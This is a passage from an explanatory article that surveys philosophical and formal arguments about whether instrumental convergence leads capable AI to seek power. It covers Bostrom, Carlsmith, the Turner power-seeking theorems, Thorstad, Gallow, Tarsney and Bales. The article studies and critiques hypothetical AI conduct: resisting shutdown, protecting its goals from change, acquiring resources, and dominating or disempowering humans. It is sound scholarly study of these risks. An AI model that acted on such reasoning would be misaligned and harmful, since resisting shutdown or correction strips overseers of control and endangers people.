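# Power-seeking AI and harm to humans: does instrumental convergence imply existential catastrophe?

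## What is the argument, and which step is in dispute?

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Money, information and staying alive, for example, help both someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to win chess tournaments. Since about 2008, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have applied the idea to machines. They reason that if power helps with nearly any goal, then capable AI systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek it, even if their goals sound harmless. Many of these writers draw the much stronger conclusion that such systems would take control of the world away from humanity or kill everyone. Most critics grant that power is useful but dispute the inference from there to disaster, which takes more steps than short versions of the argument suggest.

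The argument concerns artificial agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes an artificial agent, very roughly, as a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. A language model answering a single question hardly fits this description. The same model fits much better when it runs inside software that turns its plans into actions and feeds back the results. In this debate, an AI "wants" something if it steers towards it, whether or not it is conscious or has anything like human greed.

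### Goals and intelligence

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A student may want a degree only to get a job, and the job only to support a family, which the student may want for its own sake. The distinction matters here because the argument is an attempt to predict an AI's instrumental goals with almost no knowledge of its final ones.

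*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except to count the grains of sand on a beach or calculate more decimals of pi. If the thesis is right, we can't assume that such a machine wouldSee covering the planet in paperclip factories as stupid. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves out wisdom and moral insight. On that definition the thesis is hard to reject. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would make the program better at losing, but would not change its goal to winning.

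There are two well-developed objections. The philosophers Müller and Cannon accept orthogonality for skill at finding means, but argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that included reflecting on its own goals, and that such a mind would not keep an arbitrary goal for long. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), who summarise this case in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that many people in history have endangered large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. The other objection is based on how people now build AI. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), language models learn human values from human writing in the same process by which they gain knowledge, so they do not acquire one without the other. Such a model would not tend to propose dismantling the world if asked for a cheap way to make paperclips.

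That may be true, but it does not refute the orthogonality thesis, because Bostrom claimed only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. He says the thesis does not mean that it is easy in practice to give a machine any goal one likes. Orthogonality means that a highly intelligent machine will not necessarily be a decent one, but it does not predict which goals real systems will have.

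### From "drives" to convergent means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have a set of "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture on the paper, illustrates the reasoning with a chess-playing robot.

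A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. Careless self-improvement might change its goal, so it also has a reason to study its own workings and write its goal down clearly. The natural way to write it is as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be better off. Once the robot has a utility function, it will protect it, because a future version that no longer had chess as its goal would play less chess. It will resist being switched off for a similar reason. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced this step to the remark that a machine that plays no chess when off should try to stay on.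 The robot will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these lets it play more or better chess.

The lecture compares the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The harm comes from a remark near the end that the system has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting resources; better algorithms and more energy do not by themselves hurt anyone. That remark assumes the robot values nothing besides chess, because the example gives it only one goal. Omohundro meant the example as a warning to designers, and the qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" allows that a more carefully designed robot might not behave this way.

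Four years later, Bostrom gave the thesis the wording that most authors have used since. The thesis is that several instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would raise the chance that the agent's goal is realized "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, people with many different aims have good reason to file a tax return, but they feel no urge to do so. He lists five convergent values and gives exceptions to each, which retellings often omit.

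| Convergent means | Why it helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself has little reason to protect one particular copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged) | A future self with the same goals will go on serving them | Changing a goal may pay, for instance by making the agent's promises believable to trading partners |
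| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Learning has costs, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it |
| Technological perfection | Better tools turn the same inputs into more of what the agent wants | Developing and adopting the tools may cost more than they bring in |
| Resource acquisition | With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Expansion may not pay for an agent without cheap technology, or with rivals of similar strength |

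The exceptions show that Bostrom's strongest claims, those about unlimited acquisition, concern a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology so advanced that one self-copying space probe could begin settling the universe. Even a small goal might lead such an agent to keep acquiring resources. If told to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then gather more resources to check the count again and again, as long as it gave up nothing it cared about and had nothing better to do. Crawford (2023), a sceptic, replies that nobody has an economic reason to build such a machine, and that fetching a coffee does not require a plan for one's personal security, let alone for ruling the world. This is a prediction about which machines people will build. It does not challenge Bostrom's logic, because Bostrom had already limited the claim to agents that give up nothing they value by acquiring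 more.

The term "power" hardly appears in either founding paper. As Tarsney points out, later writers noticed that most or all of the entries on the list of instrumental goals are forms of power, if power means the ability to achieve one's goals, and they made power the central term. Some have since tried to prove mathematically that most goals favour gaining power, but their results remain disputed. An AI that learns organic chemistry gains power in this sense without anyone else losing any.

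Bostrom concludes that an AI that cared only about the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. In a footnote, he adds that humans might be threats and are certainly physical resources. But he allows that cooperating with people might sometimes be such an AI's best course. He expects it to turn on them only once it foresees getting more decimals by destroying humanity than by continuing to cooperate.

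### Six premises

Bostrom's paper gives reasons for worry but does not lay out a full route to catastrophe. The best-known attempt to do so is Carlsmith's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion; that make and carry out plans; and that understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each taking the earlier ones as given. The premises' short labels come from the philosopher David Thorstad.

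1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives: people will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems will in fact seek power in unintended ways and with great effect. Carlsmith's yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage.
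5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the middle steps in the list. It is the reason to expect power-seeking from systems with many different faults, and the reason to think alignment is hard, since it is difficult to find useful goals that power would not serve. Carlsmith states the thesis more narrowly than Bostrom did. In his version, if a system plans strategically in pursuit of goals its designers did not intend, we should expect by default that it will also seek power in unintended ways, at least in some circumstances. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

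In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its goals makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This behaviour is misaligned and may do serious harm, but the AI is not acquiring extra computers or resisting its operators. It could conceivably even plan cleverly on town A's behalf without ever considering such steps. Training might produce such systems, because trainers will punish any power-seeking they see. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because the system would have to understand how gaining power could help town A and yet disregard this every time.

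### Money and bank robbery

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's formula already contains an inference, and that the argument for catastrophe needs another one on top. He separates three claims, in rising order of strength:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
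- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an illustration. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he does pursue it: he hopes to be paid every month. It does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Still fewer people seek total and permanent control over humanity, and most would not enjoy having it. Goal Realization is a claim about individual goals, but an agent's actions depend on all of its goals together, including those that the robbery would damage.

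Carlsmith had already responded to a version of this objection, that most humans are not especially power-hungry. He answered that their restraint owes a lot to their circumstances. People live under laws and among others of roughly equal strength. Nearly anyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but for most people founding a billion-dollar company is not worth the struggle.

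The check and bank examples are consistent. The check example shows that people take power when it is easy to get, and picking up the check robs nobody. Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with robbing the bank, so something other than fear of the police holds him back. An AI much stronger than its surroundings would also be mostly free of external restraints, so its conduct would depend on whether it had internal ones.

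Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. Catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or that values some other goal so highly that this harm hardly matters by comparison. The usual evidence for expecting such severe misalignment comes from small systems, such as a game-playing agent that trainers rewarded for opening chests and that began hoarding keys. Thorstad thinks that systems with a broad understanding of human concerns are much less likely to go so badly wrong. Carlsmith worries that a capable system will understand what people want regardless of its own goals, and may not want the same things itself.

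Thorstad shows that the argument needs a premise about how badly AI goals will go wrong, and that the usefulness of power cannot establish that premise. But the premise he targets, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is perhaps stronger than the argument needs. It covers a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith needs only some sufficiently capable deployed systems to go wrong. Tarsney's reconstruction requires even less, only that if agents tend by default to pursue power, developers should not be extremely confident before releasing a new agent that training has removed the tendency. This supports the claim that catastrophe is a risk, but is far too weak to support a prediction that it will happen.

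### What would count as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Carlsmith takes the notion from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agent that humans may give rise to. Whether a future with AI systems in charge would be a catastrophe therefore depends on how good that future would be and on how one measures potential, which Ord leaves open. If potential means the best future still available, a permanent tyranny destroys little of it, since the tyrants could always choose to be kind. If it means the future's expected value, merely discovering that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought would count as a catastrophe.

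People could also be disempowered without going extinct, living in comfort but with no say over anything that matters. Tarsney lists three reasons to expect disaster from a superhuman AI that seeks power. The loss of human control might be terrible in itself. The AI might go on to achieve final goals that leave no room for people. Or it might kill or enslave people while gaining power, so that they could never threaten its position.

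Even if power is useful for most goals, several unsettled steps remain before the argument reaches existential catastrophe. First, AI systems would have to seek power because it is useful, given the goals their training actually gives them. Bales and colleagues stress that these goals may be quite atypical of the goals a mind could have. Second, the systems would have to want more power than they could get by working and trading within the law. Carlsmith himself notes that an AI might gain much of its power by selling people useful things. Third, they would have to prevail against governments, companies and other AI systems. Fourth, their gain would have to be a lasting loss for humanity. Finally, the resulting world would have to be far worse than the one people could otherwise have made.

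## What do the theorems about power-seeking prove?

Informal arguments for instrumental convergence rely on examples, and a critic can always answer with a different example, so several researchers have tried to prove the thesis mathematically. The best-known attempt, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), proves that in many simple environments most possible goals give an agent reason to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Most of the dispute is about what the proofs imply for AI systems that people train for a purpose, in a world with other agents.

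### A world of states and rewards

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The environment has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that leads to the next state with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A reward function, R, gives every state a number, and the agent aims to maximize its total reward over time. A discount rate, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as the same reward now. When γ is near 0, only the next step matters, and at γ = 1 only the long-run average does.

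A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy gets the largest possible total. Let V(s, γ) stand for that largest total, starting from state s. It depends on the reward function, since a good place to start for one goal may be a bad one for another. To measure how powerful an agent is in state s, Turner and colleagues average over many reward functions, drawn from some probability distribution:

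POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

E means the average over the distribution. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is roughly the reward per step that an agent starting from s would get if it received a goal at random and pursued it perfectly.

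POWER assumes that the agent pursues its goal perfectly, which is a strong assumption. By this measure, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers wins. Turner and colleagues give this example themselves and propose a variant of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows.

For example, suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or a hub, from which it can move to any one of three other states and stay there forever. Each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent gets whatever reward that state happens to have. The hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, because the agent can choose the best of the three states.

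For a perfectly patient agent, only the four lasting states matter, including shutdown, and it should head for whichever has the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so shutdown is best in one case in four and going to the hub is best in the other three. For a less patient agent, the reward it gets at the hub on the way also matters, and the chance that shutdown is best is 1/2 − γ/4. That is 27.5% when γ is 0.9 and 50% when γ is 0.

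This calculation doesn't depend on what shutdown is like. Shutdown is best in only one case in four, but so is each of the three states reachable through the hub. Going to the hub is best more often because it leaves three lasting states available, while the other choice leads only to shutdown.

### What "most goals" means

The one-in-four figure depends on the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't need this assumption, because nobody knows how the goals of future AI systems will be distributed, and some distributions favour shutdown. For instance, if the only possible reward function rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the most POWER.

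For any reward function, the theorems cover every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 10 and the three states behind the hub at 5, 2 and 1. This agent shuts itself down. But only six of the 24 possible orderings of the four numbers leave the 10 on shutdown. The other 18 put it behind the hub, so three quarters of the orderings favour the hub even though the original does not.

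Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. They write f ≥ₘₒₛₜ g when, for every starting reward function or distribution, at least as many relabellings make f greater than g as make it smaller. "Most" therefore means at least half of the relabellings that aren't ties, not most of the goals that an AI developer is likely to produce.

One of their two main results is about power itself. Let F(s) be the set of visit patterns open to an agent in state s, where a visit pattern records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns F(s′) into part of F(s). Whenever this is so,

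POWER(s, γ) ≥ₘₒₛₜ POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1.

In words, states with more options have more power under most relabellings. (The full version ignores any visit pattern in F(s′) that no reward function would make uniquely best.)

Their other main result is about what agents do. Let X and Y be two sets of long-run patterns that a perfectly patient agent could settle into, and let P(X) be the probability that it does best by settling into one of those in X. If X contains a copy of Y, and neither set shares any states with the agent's other worthwhile patterns, then

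P(X) ≥ₘₒₛₜ P(Y).

In the example, X consists of the three states behind the hub and Y of shutdown alone. If a reward function favours Y, swapping the rewards of Y with those of its copy inside X produces a reward function that favours X. Each reward function that favours Y is therefore paired with a different one that favours X, so those favouring Y cannot outnumber those favouring X. A similar theorem holds at every discount rate, but it requires the complete paths after one action to contain a copy of the complete paths after the other. The hub example doesn't meet this condition, because shutdown is one step away and the other lasting states are two steps away.

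Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state. Staying alive leads to thousands of other lasting patterns, so most reward functions favour it, though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of reward functions favour staying alive. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised this guarantee to at least three quarters for a toy environment much like the hub example. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

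Optimal agents don't always seek POWER, so the theorems are not true by definition. In another of the small environments that Turner and colleagues describe, going north lets the agent reach any of three lasting states, while going north-east takes it more directly to two of the same three. North has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but with random rewards only one agent in three does best by going there, because the others can reach the state they prefer sooner by going north-east.

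### Shutdown is not disempowerment

The model contains no other agent. The ghosts in Pac-Man are part of the environment, and follow fixed rules whatever the player wants. So the theorems can't show that an agent gains power at someone else's expense. Turner and colleagues do go on to suggest that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they label this a conjecture. They say that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking would disempower others, and that their results are no proof that a superintelligent AI would seek power. (An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe, deals with resources more directly.)

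Thorstad builds his first objection on this gap. If an AI were already set on disempowering humanity, a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't turn it off. But an argument for catastrophe also has to explain why the AI would aim at anything that disempowers people, and the theorems don't give a reason. In the theorems' sense, having power just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent that wants to save the whales would want too.

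A defender can grant all of this and still think the result important. Switching off a misbehaving system is the obvious remedy, and Turner and colleagues offer their theorem as a reason to doubt that this will always work. A defender might also argue that an agent can keep its options open only by taking resources and stopping people from interfering. Thorstad replies that people also value keeping their options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them. The theorems count how many goals favour an option but do not measure how much an agent would sacrifice for it.

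### Dreamland

In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the model's single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave, and it only does harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the hub example, replacing the shutdown state with nine sheep-counting states would raise the share of agents that choose this option from one in four to nine in twelve.

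If defenders accept that agents would go to Dreamland, then people could easily avert the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching AI systems about it. Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, and value them alike. But they would then be giving up the method that produced the original result, which was to count shutdown as one state and the alternatives as many.

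The second reply is surely the better one, and I think most defenders would give it.

Most goals that people would give an AI concern the outside world, and an agent that can still act can change the outside world in more ways than an inactive one. But this argument relies on a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was appealing because it didn't need one.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

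Thorstad also asks why relabelled goals should matter, since an agent acts on the goals it actually has. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the relabellings favour a crime. But adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to have grown up to be a criminal. Relabelled goals are a reason for concern only if the agent could easily have ended up with them, and that depends on how it learned its values, which the model leaves out.

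Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems describe what might happen if designers used no judgement, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make. He also warns against confusing the training reward with whatever the trained system comes to pursue internally.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wrote that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no other information, and that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They added that reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard to find. A defender can also argue that training removes goals that cause bad behaviour in the situations trainers test, but may not settle how the agent values situations it has never met, such as a real opportunity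 to escape shutdown. Counting how many goals favour power-seeking is less arbitrary if we count only those that fit the training equally well, rather than all possible goals, but it still assumes that training favours none of them over the others.

Later theorems relax the assumption that the agent behaves optimally, which no real system does. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. His work with Tadepalli covers "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar published a paper on trained agents in 2023. These extensions answer the objection that the original theorem covered only perfect agents. But Thorstad points out that they too establish a tendency to keep options open or avoid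 shutdown, not to seek power over people. And showing that trainers could point a system at many bad outcomes doesn't show that they are likely to. In 2026, Turner himself published a criticism of arguments that count plans.

### Desires drawn at random

Thorstad objects that the theorems ignore what we know about AI goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow instead supposes that we know nothing about those goals and examines how much instrumental convergence is left. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone makes any of her choices predictable.

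Each possible world W has a score, D(W), for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The expected utility of an act is the average of these scores, weighted by how likely each world is if she performs the act. When desires are drawn at random, every world has the same expected score, scores above and below that value are equally likely, and the scores of different worlds are independent. Gallow also assumes that the description of a world includes what Sia did in it. She may therefore care about her own actions, and might, for example, prefer to continue calculating pi rather than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms.

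Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. Gallow finds three biases when Sia has three or more acts to choose from or makes several choices in a row.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. A single die shows five or more one time in three, but the average of ten dice is hardly ever that high. Similarly, the expected utility of an act with one certain result varies widely with her desires, while an act with many possible results averages them out. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. This result also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The effect can be mild. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that with n acts, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing each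 one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose that if she changes them she will later pick prize a, and if she keeps them she can pick either a or b. She keeps her desires in two of these three possible worlds, so if each world is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three. Gallow largely confirms only this item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

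Finally, Sia favours choices that lead to more choices later. If she can take only one of a hundred prizes, offered one per day, she takes the first only if it is her favourite. The arithmetic is the same as in the hub example, and the bias here is strong.

Gallow finds no bias towards self-preservation, for two reasons. First, Sia's survival does not reliably leave less to chance. She would be a new and disruptive presence in the world, so her survival might make the future harder to predict. Second, a bias towards having further choices can favour risking death. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the plans open to her begin by playing, so with random desires she will probably play.

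The example proves that the two tastes don't always go together, but it is an unusual case. The safe option keeps Sia alive but leaves her nothing further to decide, whereas ordinarily an agent keeps having choices by staying alive. Showing which pattern is more common would require an argument about the situations AI systems will actually face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to situations.

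A reader of the draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that most random goals would favour improving technology early, to gain more control over the world later. Gallow replied that two biases pull in opposite directions, since plans that seek power are more numerous but also less predictable, and that he did not know which was stronger. The reader answered that comparing whole plans in pairs is the wrong test. An agent with a million moves could use them all on small changes to the world, or it could improve its technology first and then make 999,999 larger changes. A plan of one kind may be as likely to beat a plan of the other as to lose to it, yet nearly all the best plans might begin with better technology. Similarly, in the hub example, each of any two lasting states is equally likely to be the better one, but three quarters of agents start by going to the hub. The reader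 also proposed a fully predictable world in which technology makes each move stronger without adding any moves. Neither of Gallow's biases would operate there, and the reader still expected technology to be worth improving, but offered no proof.

Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default. One action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. He also doubts that the biases would favor eliminating humanity. Other agents force decisions on Sia, so a future without people might offer her fewer choices, and people's response to an attack would be hard to predict.

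### When can we rank options by power?

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. Like Gallow, he considers an agent that maximizes expected utility and whose goals are unknown, but he assumes less about how those goals are distributed. He requires only that the distribution treat all outcomes alike, rule out no set of goals in advance, and give no weight to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

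Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent that can set the chance of rain anywhere from 0 to 100%, with sunshine otherwise, has more power over the weather than one that can only set it to 50%. Tarsney makes "a wider range" precise in several ways, and for each he proves how often a random agent would prefer the more powerful of two positions.

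| What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and some others (inclusion) | More often than not |
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, with room to adjust each of them in any direction (interiority) | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of every lottery that the weaker one offers, and some others | At least as often as not |
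| A relabelled copy of every lottery that the weaker one offers, with room to adjust each in any direction | More often than not |

The results with relabelled copies are closely related to Turner's. Inclusion and interiority are different because they require the very same outcomes, not copies of them. Turning shutdown into a network of sheep-counting rooms would not make it outrank the alternatives by inclusion or interiority, because it still wouldn't offer their outcomes. But these two rankings seldom apply, since nearly every real choice closes off something that another choice would have left open.

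Tarsney thinks inclusion gives some support to the idea that survival is a convergent goal. A destroyed agent can no longer act, so it has only one lottery available. If it survived, it could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it would have others to choose from. He makes a similar argument about information, since an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it.

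This argument fails under Gallow's assumptions because they allow Sia to care whether she is destroyed or merely idle, so sitting still and being destroyed do not give her "the same lottery". A few possible agents do care about that difference for its own sake. But if most real systems care mainly about results in the outside world, Tarsney's idealization will be closer to the truth than Gallow's. Mathematics will not resolve their disagreement about survival, because they largely disagree about what goals can be about.

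If one position is more powerful than another in the sense of interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent would accept at least some small chance of a bad outcome to reach it, though how large a chance depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it might well fail and failure would leave it much worse off. But he remarks that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

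He then proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one will choose the first option, because the second would leave at least a 1/6 chance of the outcome it doesn't want. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 and the first would give it only 1/3. Neither option gives more power to both agents, so we can't say which one an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals.

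The difficulty shrinks as an agent comes closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximizes expected utility can do no better than absolute power, because it could then secure any outcome it wants and avoid any it fears. Power that falls slightly short of absolute is nearly as attractive, because slightly changing the probabilities of outcomes only slightly changes expected utility. An AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power would therefore have an incentive to seek it under most goals, unless it expected to do very well without it or the attempt had severe drawbacks.

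An agent might still resist the temptation if it intrinsically dislikes seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. That reply does not apply to systems whose trainers have tried to instil the dislike, and Tarsney says he has not shown that real AI goals will be anything like random.

He contrasts an AI within reach of near-absolute power with one that exists among many others of comparable strength, much as people do now. In that world, even the strongest agent cannot hope to control everything, and pursuing power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. We may then be able to infer rather little about what such an AI will do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

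## If an AI gains power, must humans lose it?

The theorems don't establish what happens to other agents when an AI gains power. Tarsney notes that one agent can have power in his sense without others lacking it. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each is so meek that they would accept any toppings another proposed. All of them then have absolute power at the same time. If they want different toppings and stop giving way, one friend can be sure of getting anchovies only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is then at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss. He leaves it to others to work out exactly when power is rivalrous.

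Stavrianos wrote up a project, mentored by Turner, on power among several agents. According to a follow-up, *Game Theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility*, the project proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, as when people divide a fixed sum of money. It also partly established that POWER is not scarce when all players receive the same payoff. Humans and a misaligned AI would probably fall between these extremes, because they would want different things but might both lose from a war. For such mixed cases, the follow-up only hypothesizes that scarcity depends on how well the players' goals agree.

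### Two meanings of "power"

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales assumes that AI systems will gain a great deal of power and asks whether humans would then lose theirs. His answer relies on a distinction from political philosophy between power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power over somebody, the ability to make that person do what they would not otherwise do.

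One agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing out. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and so be able to do more, and her patients can do more too, because they are healthy. Power over is always held over somebody, but even that person may not be worse off. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and careers, so it would be strange to say that the coach disempowers them. Strictly, then, only illegitimate power over others guarantees that somebody loses out. Bales mostly leaves open what makes such power illegitimate, but he thinks it matters whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it.

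The conclusion of the quickest argument for human disempowerment does not follow, because the argument uses "power" in these two senses. Its premises are that whenever one party gains power, another loses it, and that AI systems will gain power. The conclusion is that others will lose power, probably including humans. The first premise is true of illegitimate power over others. But the second premise rests on instrumental convergence, which concerns power-to. Carlsmith defines power as the type of thing that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money or technology.

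It is easy to confuse power-to with power-over. In the 2025 version of Carlsmith's argument that Thorstad uses, the fourth premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power "over humans". The usual support for this premise is instrumental convergence, which shows only that they would want power-to. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, avoids the problem by claiming that disempowering humanity is itself useful for a large range of misaligned goals. But this claim needs its own defence, because it isn't obvious why an AI that wants more decimals of pi would get them faster if people had no power. Bales examines two possible reasons.

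### Three ways to lose power

People can lose power in several ways, and Bales distinguishes three.

To be dominated is to be under someone's illegitimate power. An AI that ran a country's banks and army could order people to work for it and ruin anyone who refused. On one influential view, the ability to control people is enough for domination, even if it is never used, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated. Bales thinks that very powerful AI systems would plausibly dominate humans in this sense even if they never gave an order, though systems that cared about people might build safeguards against it. He concentrates on the harder question of whether AI systems would actually use that power.

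People are incapacitated when they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, including the ability to get food and shelter, form friendships and find meaningful things to do. Automated factories that took over most of the world's farmland and fresh water would incapacitate people even if no machine told them what to do.

Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. For example, people might live comfortably on the profits of AI-run companies while AI systems decided what to research, what to build and whether to settle other planets. A human dictatorship would not count as disenfranchisement in this sense, because humanity would still shape its future, even if it did so badly.

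Much of the writing on AI takeover is about disenfranchisement, which Bales also connects with extinction. At present, people who want humanity to survive make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and disenfranchisement would remove that safeguard.

### Labour and threats

Bales repairs the quick argument in two ways. In both, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will get the power they seek and that their goals will not include respect for human flourishing. He himself guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

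One way to repair the argument starts from the fact that power over people can help an AI gain the power to achieve its goals. The AI could use their physical and intellectual labour. People might also switch the AI off or build a competing system, so controlling them would protect the power it already had.

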